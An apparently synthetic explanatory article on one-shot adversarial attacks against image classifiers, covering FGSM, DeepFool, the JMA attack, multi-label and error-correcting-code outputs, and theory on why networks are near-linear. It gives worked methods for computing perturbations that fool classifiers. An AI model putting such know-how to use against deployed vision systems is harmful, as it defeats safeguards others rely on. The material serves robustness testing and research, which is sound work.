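# One-shot adversarial examples: when a single linear step changes a network's decision and when it does not

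## What is a one-shot adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier's decision about it changes. Most methods for making one compute how the classifier's output responds to the input, move the input a little, and repeat, sometimes thousands of times. A one-shot adversarial example needs only one such computation. The attacker replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the original input, solves for the smallest change that would alter the decision if the approximation were exact, and applies that change. Neural networks are not linear, so it is not obvious that this should ever work.

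### Classifiers and perturbations

An image classifier takes as input a list x of m numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color value of each pixel. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the ImageNet photo collection, has m = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The network turns these numbers into n raw scores, called logits, and a fixed rule turns the logits into a decision. In the most common design, each class has one logit and the rule picks the class with the largest. The logits vary continuously with the pixels, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the decision the same. The decision changes when a different logit becomes the largest. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and an attack is a search for a small change to the image that crosses it.

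The standard example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image network called GoogLeNet labeled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a perturbation, written δ, that moved every input value up or down by the same small amount, about one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale of ordinary image files. GoogLeNet labeled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both. The method they used to compute δ, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step.

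The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", compared deliberate perturbations of handwritten digits with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, made the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed for the specific classifier under attack, reduced its accuracy to zero.

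Computing a one-shot adversarial example requires knowledge of the network. The attacker here has the network's weights, so they can calculate exactly how each output responds to each pixel. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says such attacks rest on very strong assumptions. It also gives the main reason for studying them, which is to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

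### Two goals and two problems

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the network's decision at all. A targeted attack must produce a particular decision that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder because leaving the current class is not enough. Szegedy and colleagues made targeted examples against the network AlexNet, altering a varied set of images so that it labeled all of them "ostrich". The definition of success varies between papers that use a target class, and this affects reported success rates. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the target class only to steer the search and accepts any misclassification, whereas *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if it produces the target class. The Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (JMA), introduced in the latter paper, is a targeted attack designed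 around a single linear step.

What should the attacker minimize or maximize? Szegedy and colleagues posed the question as a smallest-perturbation problem. Write φ(x) for the decision on input x and t for the target:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to φ(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The goal is to find the valid image nearest to x that the classifier labels t. The second condition keeps every color value within the range an image can hold. For an untargeted attack, φ(x + δ) ≠ φ(x) replaces the first condition.

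This problem is hard to solve because the set of images with label t can have almost any shape. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution by minimizing a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for the target label, which is small when the classifier favors that label. They searched over the weight until the result had the target label. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, but a neural network's loss is not. Each trial weight also requires a separate optimization.

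In a second family of attacks, the attacker fixes a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and looks for the change within it that does the most damage to the classifier's output. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into these two families, minimum-norm and fixed-budget. An exact answer to the smallest-perturbation problem would show whether any given budget is large enough. For example, if the nearest adversarial example lies at distance 0.5, a budget of 0.4 is too small and a budget of 0.6 is enough. Real attacks return only an upper bound on that distance, as Scionis and colleagues point out, so failing to find a nearby adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

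A one-shot attack, as defined here, is a minimum-norm attack because the linear approximation determines both the direction and the length of the step. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, so its step is as long as the budget allows, even when a shorter one would change the network's decision.

### Measuring the size of a change

Both problems need a measure of size, and two are in common use. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares:

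‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²).

The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value, whatever happens to the others.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on whether we use the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing one color value from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in both norms. Changing every value by 1/255 instead reduces the maximum norm to about 0.004 but increases the Euclidean norm to about 1.52, because it adds up small changes to 150,528 values. An attacker who minimizes the Euclidean norm is therefore solving a different problem from one who minimizes the maximum norm, and their solutions look different.

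Euclidean length also grows with the number of pixels, so it is awkward for comparing images of different sizes. Dividing it by √m gives the root-mean-square change per value, and multiplying that by 255 converts it to gray levels, where one gray level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) use this unit in *How Local Is Local Enough?* and give the same figure of 1.52 for the Euclidean length of a one-gray-level change at ImageNet size. The "ostrich" images had an average distortion of 0.0065, or about 1.7 gray levels.

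### The linear approximation

The gradient of one output is the list of its derivatives with respect to all m input values. It points in the direction in which that output rises fastest. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction that increases the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

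A network has n outputs and so n gradients. Stacked as the rows of a matrix, they form the Jacobian J. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input value j. For a network with a thousand classes and 150,528 inputs, J holds about 150 million numbers. It also yields a prediction for any perturbation, the first-order Taylor approximation:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

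Here f(x) is the vector of outputs at the original input and Jδ is the linear prediction of how they change. For a linear function the two sides are equal. For any other function that is differentiable at x, the error shrinks faster than the perturbation, so the prediction can be made as accurate as needed by making δ small enough. Differentiability alone does not determine how small that is, and an attacker cannot make δ arbitrarily small because it has to reach the boundary.

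A one-variable example shows how a linear step can fail. Suppose the attacker moves the image in a fixed direction, and let t now stand for the distance moved. Let g(t) be the target's logit minus the current class's logit. The decision changes when g rises past zero. Since g(0) = −2 and the slope there is 1, the tangent line −2 + t predicts a crossing at t = 2. All three curves below have this tangent at t = 0.

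| Curve g(t) | Predicted crossing | True crossing | g at the predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + t | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 + t − 0.1t² | 2 | 2.76 | −0.4 |
| −2 + t + 0.25t² | 2 | 1.46 | 1 |

On the straight line the prediction is right, and the decision changes just beyond t = 2. The second curve flattens, so the tangent predicts the crossing too early, the step falls short, and the image keeps its old label. If the flattening is a little stronger, with 0.15 in place of 0.1, the curve peaks at about −0.33 and never reaches zero, so no step of any length in that direction would work. The third curve steepens, so the tangent predicts the crossing too late, and the step succeeds but is over a third longer than necessary.

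A single step can thus succeed even when the linear prediction is poor. Success shows that the error did not prevent the step from crossing the decision boundary, but it does not show that the network was linear along the way. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured both kinds of error in trained image networks, with some responses larger and others smaller than the Jacobian predicts.

### From outputs to decisions

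With many outputs, the step can also miss because the prediction is about right for the target's logit but wrong for another output that matters. The number of such outputs depends on how the network encodes its decisions, and three encoding schemes recur in the work on JMA.

One-hot encoding is the design already described, with one output per class. The name comes from the label vector, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The softmax function usually converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one, so raising the target's logit lowers the probability of every other class. This makes the attack comparatively simple, because the attacker only has to raise one logit until it is the largest. Errors in predicting the other logits don't matter as long as those logits stay below the target's.

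Error-correcting output codes (ECOC), an idea borrowed from telecommunications, assign each class a codeword, which is a string of +1s and −1s. The network produces one output between −1 and 1 for each position in the string, and the predicted class is the one whose codeword has the largest inner product with these outputs. A few outputs can therefore be wrong without changing the decision.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tondi and colleagues used Hadamard codewords of length 16, any two of which differ in exactly 8 positions. If the outputs match the true class's codeword perfectly, their correlation is 16 with that codeword and 0 with the target's. Flipping one output where the two codewords differ changes the correlations to 14 and 2. After four flips both are 8, and a fifth puts the target ahead, 10 to 6. The attacker could instead push all eight differing outputs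 a little past zero. Either way, the attacker must change more than one output, which is why researchers have proposed ECOC as a defense.

A multi-label classifier has one output for each label, such as car, person or dog, and assigns the label if that output passes its own threshold, independently of the others. With the 20 object categories of the VOC2012 photo collection, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of labels. In one example from Tondi and colleagues, the original photograph has the single label "car". The altered version loses that label and gains nine others, including person, cat, cow and potted plant, while the remaining ten stay off.

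That attack had to satisfy twenty conditions at once, moving ten outputs across their thresholds and keeping the other ten where they were. The outputs all depend on the same pixels, so a change that turns on "cow" may well turn on "horse" too. Pushing the outputs one at a time can undo earlier progress, so the attacker needs a single perturbation that accounts for all of them. The Jacobian has a row for each output, so it contains the required information to first order. But the linear prediction also has to be more accurate than with one-hot encoding, because an error in any of the twenty outputs can spoil the result.

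### One-shot success and its price

The full step, δ*, is the smallest perturbation that would reach the target decision if the linear prediction were exact. An attack succeeds in one shot if adding δ*, computed from a single Jacobian, to the original input produces that decision. An attack that has to move the input and recompute the derivatives is not one-shot, even if it finishes quickly. Tondi and colleagues write that JMA should in principle always succeed in one shot, and they attribute its misses to the linear assumption holding only in a small neighborhood of the input.

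Researchers judge both one-step and iterative attacks by their success rate and distortion. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end with the decision the attacker wanted, and distortion is the size of the perturbation. Both measures are needed because an attacker with no limit on distortion could replace the picture with a photograph of the target class and succeed every time, while an attack that works only on images close to the decision boundary will have tiny distortions. Pushing harder toward the target generally raises the success rate but also increases distortion. Cinà and colleagues therefore measure the success rate at each distortion budget, as the share of inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example within that budget. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. Researchers often summarize the curve with one number, such as the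 median distortion, which is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

Comparing such numbers requires care with units. Tondi and colleagues label their distortion measure "MSE", for mean square error, but their formula is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is a root-mean-square. A value of 0.0001 is about 0.03 gray levels if it is a root-mean-square, and about 2.6 gray levels if it is a mean square.

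## How is the single step computed?

An attacker must first choose how to measure the size of a perturbation and which outputs have to change. The simplest choices give a one-line formula, while the most general require solving a small optimization problem. Every version uses only derivatives at the original input and would be exact if the network were linear.

### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM works on the classifier's loss. Write L(x) for the loss on the image's correct label and g for its gradient. To first order,

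L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₘδₘ.

The attacker wants the largest possible loss while changing no input value by more than a budget B. The budget applies to each value separately, so changing one pixel leaves just as much room to change the next. The best choice is therefore to move every value by the full B, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = B · sign(g).

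The predicted rise in the loss is B(|g₁| + … + |gₘ|), or B‖g‖₁, with every pixel adding a positive amount. If the derivatives keep the same average size, doubling the number of pixels doubles the rise, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at B. Random noise does not build up this way, because its contributions are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss on the target label and moves every pixel value in the opposite direction to lower that loss.

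The formula is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and converts it into a probability. The loss is a curved function of that sum, but it always rises as the sum moves toward the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the sum furthest also raises the loss the most. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With B = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%.

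### The distance to one boundary

FGSM takes the length of its step from the budget. To find the shortest step that works, the attacker has to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Consider a classifier with two classes and one score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and suppose for now that the score is linear with gradient w. If f(x) = −2 and w = (3, 4), the attacker needs a perturbation with 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 2. Many perturbations satisfy this equation. The shortest one points along w, because a step of a given length changes a linear score most when it follows the gradient. The gradient has length 5, so the score rises by 5 per unit of distance, and the attacker has to go 2/5 = 0.4. The step is (0.24, 0.32). In general,

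δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²,

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the score gap divided by the gradient norm. This is the basic step of an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015). For a neural network they put the gradient at the current image in place of w. They also point out that, with two classes, repeating the step amounts to Newton's method, the textbook way of finding where a curve crosses zero by following its tangent.

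For the shortest step in the maximum norm, the attacker changes both values by the same amount, 2/7 ≈ 0.286, where 7 is |3| + |4|. Compared with the shortest Euclidean step, the largest single change falls from 0.32 to 0.286, and the Euclidean length rises from 0.4 to 0.404. The direction is the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM. For two classes, FGSM is therefore the maximum-norm version of the DeepFool step, with a fixed budget instead of a computed length.

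With more than two classes, each other class has its own boundary with the current one. The gap is now the difference between the two classes' logits, and the gradient is the difference between their gradients. Suppose the network labels a picture "dog", and the logit is 2 lower for "wolf" and 3 lower for "cat". If the gradient differences have lengths 4 for "wolf" and 10 for "cat", the boundaries lie at distances 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3, so "cat" is nearer even though "wolf" has the higher logit. An untargeted attacker only has to cross one boundary, so in a linear model, ignoring limits on pixel values, a step to the nearest one solves the smallest-perturbation problem exactly.

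Dividing by the gradient norm also makes the result independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its decisions unchanged and makes both the gaps and the gradients ten times larger, so the computed distances stay the same. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, prove this invariance for their own attack, which uses the same ratio. By contrast, the gradient of the usual softmax loss on a correctly classified image shrinks toward zero as the logits grow. A computer may eventually round it to zero, and FGSM then has no gradient sign to set the direction of its step.

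### Moving several outputs by chosen amounts

A targeted attack on an ECOC or multi-label network has to change several outputs at once. Suppose the attacker has already chosen how much each of the n outputs should change and listed these changes in a vector d. An image has far more pixels than the network has outputs, so infinitely many perturbations δ satisfy Jδ = d, and the task is to find the shortest.

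Any solution splits into two parts, one that is a weighted sum of the rows of J and one at right angles to all of those rows. The part at right angles has no effect on the outputs, according to the linear prediction, and only makes the perturbation longer. The shortest solution leaves it out and so has the form δ = Jᵀa, with one weight in a for each output. Putting this into Jδ = d gives JJᵀa = d, and therefore

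δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with squared length ‖δ‖₂² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

For a network with 20 labels, the matrix JJᵀ has 20 rows and 20 columns, whatever the size of the image. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the outputs' gradients. The other entries are inner products between pairs of gradients, and they measure how much a step that raises one output also raises another. With a single output, the formula reduces to the DeepFool step.

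Tondi and colleagues derive the same formula with a least-squares argument. Their proof assumes that JᵀJ is positive definite, which cannot be true when a network has fewer outputs than inputs, but the result is still correct because it also follows from the splitting argument.

The inverse exists only if J has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. If two outputs had identical gradients, no small perturbation could raise one without changing the other. Softmax probabilities always violate this condition because they add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and each row of J is minus the sum of the others. Logits do not have to add up to a fixed value, and Tondi and colleagues applied JMA to the logits in all their experiments. They found that J always had full rank when an attack needed few iterations. In long runs, J sometimes lacked full rank, which made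 the attack fail.

The required step can become very large even before the Jacobian loses rank. Suppose two outputs have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are almost parallel. To raise the first output by 1 and keep the second fixed, the attacker needs δ = (1, −100). Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, note that methods that repeatedly invert a Jacobian are known for such instabilities. They describe an alternative from robotics that moves along Jᵀd instead of computing an inverse. If moving in that direction can bring the outputs closer to their goal, a short enough step will do so. However, the formula doesn't give the step's length, and the resulting change in the outputs generally differs from d.

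Roth and colleagues also use the chain rule to connect this method to ordinary attacks. The gradient of any loss that depends on the outputs is Jᵀ times a list of weights, one per output. For the softmax loss, the weight on each wrong class is its current probability. So the gradient in FGSM and the minimum-norm solution are both weighted sums of the same rows, and what distinguishes them is how the weights arise. (FGSM then throws away everything except the signs.)

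### Choosing the target point as well

An attacker rarely cares about exact output values. Many output vectors lead to the same decision, and some require much smaller changes to the image than others. JMA therefore treats d as unknown too, and searches the target's decision region for the point that requires the smallest change.

The method needs a description of that region. Tondi and colleagues apply the ECOC decision rule to every encoding, with cᵢ as the codeword of class i. The rule covers one-hot encoding as well, because the inner product with a one-hot codeword is just the logit of that class. The target t wins, or at least ties, if

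(cᵢ − c_t)ᵀd ≤ f(x)ᵀ(c_t − cᵢ) for every other class i.

The left side is the ground that rival i gains on the target as the outputs move. The right side is the target's present lead over that rival, which is negative if the target is behind. A rival may gain ground as long as it does not use up the whole lead. Stacking the conditions into a matrix A and a list b gives Ad ≤ b, and the problem becomes

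minimize ½ dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b.

The expression to minimize is half the squared length of the perturbation, by the minimum-norm formula. It is also half a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives the attack its name. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the center of a cloud of data, relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction. Here JJᵀ takes the place of the covariance matrix that describes the spread. If we added independent noise of unit variance to every pixel, JJᵀ would be the covariance of the outputs, to first order. The attacker therefore needs a smaller perturbation to move the outputs in directions where pixel noise scatters them widely than in directions where it hardly moves them.

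Tondi and colleagues solve the problem through its dual, an equivalent problem with one unknown multiplier λᵢ for each rival class. They add λᵀ(Ad − b) to the quantity above, set the derivative with respect to d to zero and obtain d = −JJᵀAᵀλ. Substituting this leaves

minimize ½ λᵀAJJᵀAᵀλ + bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0.

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, an ordinary quadratic problem whose only condition is that no multiplier may be negative. The researchers solve it with an algorithm that adjusts one multiplier at a time, at a cost that grows linearly with the number of classes. The full step is then

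δ* = −JᵀAᵀλ*.

With one-hot encoding, this expression is a sum over the classes other than the target. Each λᵢ multiplies the gradient of the target's logit minus the gradient of class i's logit. If class i's logit would be below the target's anyway, λᵢ is zero. If only one λᵢ is positive, δ* is the DeepFool step toward the boundary between the target and class i.

The final formulas no longer contain the inverse of JJᵀ, so a computer can attempt the calculation even without full rank. Full rank guarantees that the linear model can reach the target region. Without it, the region may be unreachable, in which case the multipliers grow without limit.

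A multi-label network looks like a hard case, since with 20 labels A would have 1,048,575 rows. But when all strings of +1s and −1s are codewords, the target string has the largest inner product with the outputs exactly when every output has the same sign as the target's entry in that position. The attacker can replace the 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons with n sign conditions,

c_tj (f_j(x) + d_j) ≥ 0 for j = 1, …, n,

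and solve for n multipliers. Twenty conditions then describe the target region for 20 labels.

The original problem also requires the new image to have valid pixel values, which the calculation so far leaves out. JMA ignores this requirement when computing the step and then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. DeepFool also clips, according to Croce and Hein. Their own method instead finds the shortest step that reaches the linear boundary while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and it takes little more time than sorting the pixels.

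Clipping can leave the step too small to change the decision. In the earlier example with gradient (3, 4), suppose the two input values are 0.4 and 0.9. The step (0.24, 0.32) would push the second value to 1.22, above the maximum of 1. After clipping, that value rises by only 0.1, and the score rises by 1.12 instead of the required 2. The exact solution raises the second value by 0.1 and makes up the rest by raising the first, for a step of about (0.53, 0.1). Clipping should have little effect on small perturbations of photographs with few very dark or very bright pixels. It can remove a larger part of the step on images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are close to black or white.

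### A two-label example

A small example shows what JMA gains by choosing d. A network has three input values and two labels, and a label applies when its output is positive. At the original input the outputs are (−0.6, −0.2), and the attacker wants both labels to apply. The rows of J are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so increasing the first input value raises both outputs, increasing the second raises only the second output, and changing the third has no effect.

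The nearest point in output space where both outputs are at least zero is (0, 0). An attacker who aims for it sets d = (0.6, 0.2), which gives the equations δ₁ = 0.6 and 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.2, so δ₂ must be −1. JMA requires only that the first output rise by at least 0.6 and the second by at least 0.2. Raising the first input value by 0.6 achieves both without changing the second input value, because it raises the first output by 0.6 and the second by 1.2.

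| Step | δ | Length of δ | Predicted outputs | Distance moved in output space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest target point | (0.6, −1, 0) | 1.17 | (0, 0) | 0.63 |
| JMA's full step | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.60 | (0, 1) | 1.34 |

JMA's perturbation is about half as long as the other one but moves the outputs more than twice as far. Most of the longer perturbation changes the second input value, which only holds down an output that the attacker wanted to raise.

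The same thing is visible in the multipliers. The dual problem for this example is to minimize

½(λ₁² + 4λ₁λ₂ + 5λ₂²) − 0.6λ₁ − 0.2λ₂

over non-negative λ₁ and λ₂. The solution is λ = (0.6, 0), and since both outputs have to become positive, δ* is simply 0.6 times the first row of J. If we drop the sign condition, the minimum moves to λ = (2.6, −1) and the formula returns the longer step (0.6, −1, 0). The negative multiplier pulls the second output back to its threshold. By ruling out negative multipliers, JMA rules out spending any perturbation on undoing a useful change.

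### Attacks that use one or two logits

In this example, an attacker who considered only the first output would have found the same answer, because turning on the first label also turned on the second. That coincidence disappears if one sign in the second row of J changes, making the row (−2, 1, 0). Raising the first input value then lowers the second output.

A step of (0.6, 0, 0) again raises the first output to zero, but it drops the second from −0.2 to −1.4. The shortest step that then raises the second output to zero is (−0.56, 0.28, 0), which lowers the first to −0.56. After ten such rounds the first output is still at about −0.075, because each round removes only a fifth of the remaining gap. Curvature doesn't cause this slow progress, since the network in this example is linear. JMA solves for both outputs together and gets (0.6, 1.4, 0), of length 1.52, in one step. Both multipliers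 are positive this time, and the nearest target point in output space is also the one that requires the shortest input step.

Tondi and colleagues criticize the attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, a standard method for finding small perturbations, because its objective compares the target's logit only with the largest of the other logits. They acknowledge that this is close to optimal with one-hot encoding. With ECOC or multi-label outputs, however, an attack that handles two logits at a time may need a long series of corrections.

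A step computed from every output can still be longer than necessary if the attacker sets the wrong conditions. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) extended DeepFool to networks with many labels and let the attacker list some labels to change and others to keep. They write these conditions as inequalities but solve them as equations, with the minimum-norm formula. In the first two-label example, this gives the longer step, (0.6, −1, 0). The effect is worse for labels the attacker wants to keep. If such a label has an output of 5, safely above a threshold of zero, the equation still requires the output to fall to zero. This probably helps to explain why Tondi and colleagues describe the attack's distortions as often very large.

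A more recent attack, from *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026), has the same weakness. It targets concept bottleneck models, which first estimate attributes that a person can name, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then classify the image from those attributes. When the last stage is linear, as in Sridhar's experiments with 15 bird species, the single-step formulas are exact for changes to the attributes. Sridhar offers a quick step that considers only the boundary between the true class and the target, and a fuller one that applies a pseudo-inverse (the minimum-norm formula again) to all the target's boundaries at once. The fuller step treats inequalities as equations, so it gives all 14 other species the same score, just below the target's. This needlessly raises the scores of species that would have stayed below the target anyway. Solving a non-negative least-squares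 problem, as JMA does, would avoid this.

Two other methods choose the target point without accounting for how much the pixels must change to reach it. In *QuadAttack* (2023), the attacker specifies the network's top few guesses in order. The method keeps the inequalities and finds the closest point that satisfies them, but it measures distance in the network's internal features, then uses a step of backpropagation to translate the result into a change to the image. The LOTS attack, which Tondi and colleagues used for comparison, aims for the outputs of real images from the target class. In most of their multi-label tests of LOTS, they averaged the logits of 20 such images. With either method, the target can be close in feature space or typical of its class but still require a large change to the pixels, like (0, 0) in the first example.

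### Landing on the boundary

The smallest perturbation that reaches a region ends on its edge, so in a perfectly linear network the full step produces a tie between the target and at least one alternative. In the first two-label example, JMA leaves the first output at exactly zero, so the slightest error in the linear prediction determines whether that label turns on.

In DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 so that it crosses the decision boundary. Croce and Hein also lengthen their steps slightly for this purpose. The published version of JMA has no such overshoot, and Tondi and colleagues set the confidence margins of all the attacks they compared to zero. A JMA step therefore depends on small errors to push every output that ends on its threshold to the correct side. If those errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, a step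 with one such output would succeed half the time, and a step with five would succeed once in 32 attempts. Real errors probably don't fit these assumptions, but the calculation suggests why attacks on many labels are sensitive to small errors.

An output well above the threshold is much safer. In the first example, JMA leaves the second output at 1, so only the first is at risk. The step to the nearest target point leaves both outputs at zero, and even a 2% overshoot would put the second only 0.004 above the threshold.

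Overshoot can also make a targeted attack fail. Suppose the attacker wants to keep a label whose output is 0.5, and the full step lowers that output exactly to zero. Making the step 2% longer lowers it to −0.01, and the label turns off. It is safer to add a margin to the conditions before solving them, as Sridhar does, so that every output must clear its threshold by a fixed amount. With a margin of 0.1 in the first two-label example, JMA's step would grow from 0.6 to 0.7.

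An attack can easily go further past the decision boundary than it needs to. In *SuperDeepFool* (2023), Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured this excess for DeepFool on a network trained on CIFAR-10 by scaling down the finished perturbations and checking whether they still worked. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, most would have failed after even a slight reduction, but the success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The typical perturbation was therefore longer than necessary by more than DeepFool's 2% overshoot. The researchers suggest that DeepFool often stops well inside the new class because it stops at the first misclassified point it finds. When they searched along the finished perturbation for the boundary, the typical length on another CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.19 to 0.16.

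On the other hand, a 2% overshoot does little to offset curvature. On the flattening curve in the earlier one-variable example, −2 + t − 0.1t², lengthening the linear step by 2% raises the final score only from −0.4 to about −0.38. For the overshoot to change the decision, the coefficient 0.1 would have to be below 0.01.

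## Why might a deep network be linear enough for one step?

A deep network stacks many nonlinear layers, so it could easily be too curved for the full step to work. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary design choices keep networks close to linear. Since 2020, several groups have proved that networks with random weights are nearly linear over the distance an attack needs, and have extended the result to a few kinds of trained network.

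### The linearity hypothesis

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The researchers started from the effect that FGSM exploits, in which tiny changes to many pixels add up.

Suppose a linear classifier for a color image with m = 150,528 values has weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01, with signs unrelated to the image. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the score is typically about 0.01 × 0.5 × √m, or 1.9, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Changing every value by one gray level in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × m / 255, or 5.9, while random changes of the same size would move the score by only about 0.015. A third of a gray level in the chosen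 directions is usually enough to reverse the decision. For a handwritten digit with 784 values, the same calculation shows that it takes about 4.6 gray levels, so the larger image is easier to attack.

In this example the perturbation is shorter than the image by a factor of √m, or 388. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that an attacker can't succeed with a much shorter perturbation against a randomly chosen linear classifier. Ordinary image files round every value to a whole gray level, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to depend on changes smaller than one level.

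Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network's design keeps it close to a weighted sum of pixels, though it is not exactly one. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Designers chose such units because they make networks easier to train. Those who use S-shaped units instead tune them to stay mostly in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight. The researchers saw a conflict between making networks easy to train and making them resistant to attack. Their main evidence, that FGSM works on many networks, is indirect because a single step can also succeed on a curved function.

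### Random two-layer networks

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for networks with random weights, as in a network before training. A year earlier, Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham had shown that repeated gradient steps find adversarial examples in random ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs. Bubeck and colleagues showed that one step is enough, even in much wider networks.

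Their network has m inputs, k hidden neurons and one output, whose sign is the decision:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k.

Each wᵢ is a vector of m random weights with length close to 1, each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is the activation function, the nonlinear part of each neuron. The input has length √m, so its entries have a root-mean-square value of 1. Three quantities determine whether one step can work.

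The output is of order 1, meaning its typical size does not depend on m or k. This is because each neuron contributes a number of order 1 with a random sign. The typical size of a sum of k such numbers grows like √k, and the formula divides the sum by √k.

The gradient also has a length of order 1, because it is a sum of k vectors of length about 1 with random signs, again divided by √k. The boundary should therefore lie at a distance of order 1 if the network is close to linear.

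The second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is only of order 1/√m in the worst direction, apart from logarithmic factors. An attacker could choose this direction after seeing the weights. Over a step of length 1 in that direction, the gradient changes by about 1/√m of its own length, or about 0.3% for m = 150,528, before constants and logarithms. In a typical direction the second derivative is even smaller, about 1/m, because the neurons' curvatures have random signs and mostly cancel.

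Bubeck and colleagues describe this in terms of distance scales. At the macroscopic scale, perturbations are about as long as the input, which has length √m, and the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, perturbations are much shorter than √m, and the function is almost linear. A step of length 1 from an input of length 388 is well inside the mesoscopic range.

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input turns positive, so a ReLU network's gradient can jump over an arbitrarily short distance. Bubeck and colleagues handle these jumps by bounding how many neurons can switch on or off. For a fixed perturbation of length 1 and m = 150,528, each neuron has at most a 1.3% chance of switching under their bound. ReLU networks also have a scale much shorter than 1 at which no neuron switches and the network is exactly linear. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) call this scale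 "microscopic" in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*.

### The two theorems and their conditions

Both theorems concern a fixed input and a single step along the gradient. For any failure probability γ we choose, the step reverses the sign of f with probability at least 1 − γ over the random weights. The step's length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ), whatever the size of the input.

The first theorem covers smooth activation functions, whose slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. The function must not be constant. The conditions are

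k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and m ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the activation function. The second condition keeps the number of neurons below an exponential function of the number of inputs.

For ReLU, the conditions are

k ≥ C₁ m log² m and m / log m ≥ C₂ log⁴(k) log(1/γ),

with different constants. The network must be somewhat wider than its input, but no wider than roughly exp(m^0.24).

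Taken literally, the ReLU conditions may exclude every network of practical size. If both constants are 1 and the failure probability is 37%, the first condition requires at least 21 million neurons for an input of 150,528 values, while the second allows at most 40,000. The theorem mainly describes what happens as m grows.

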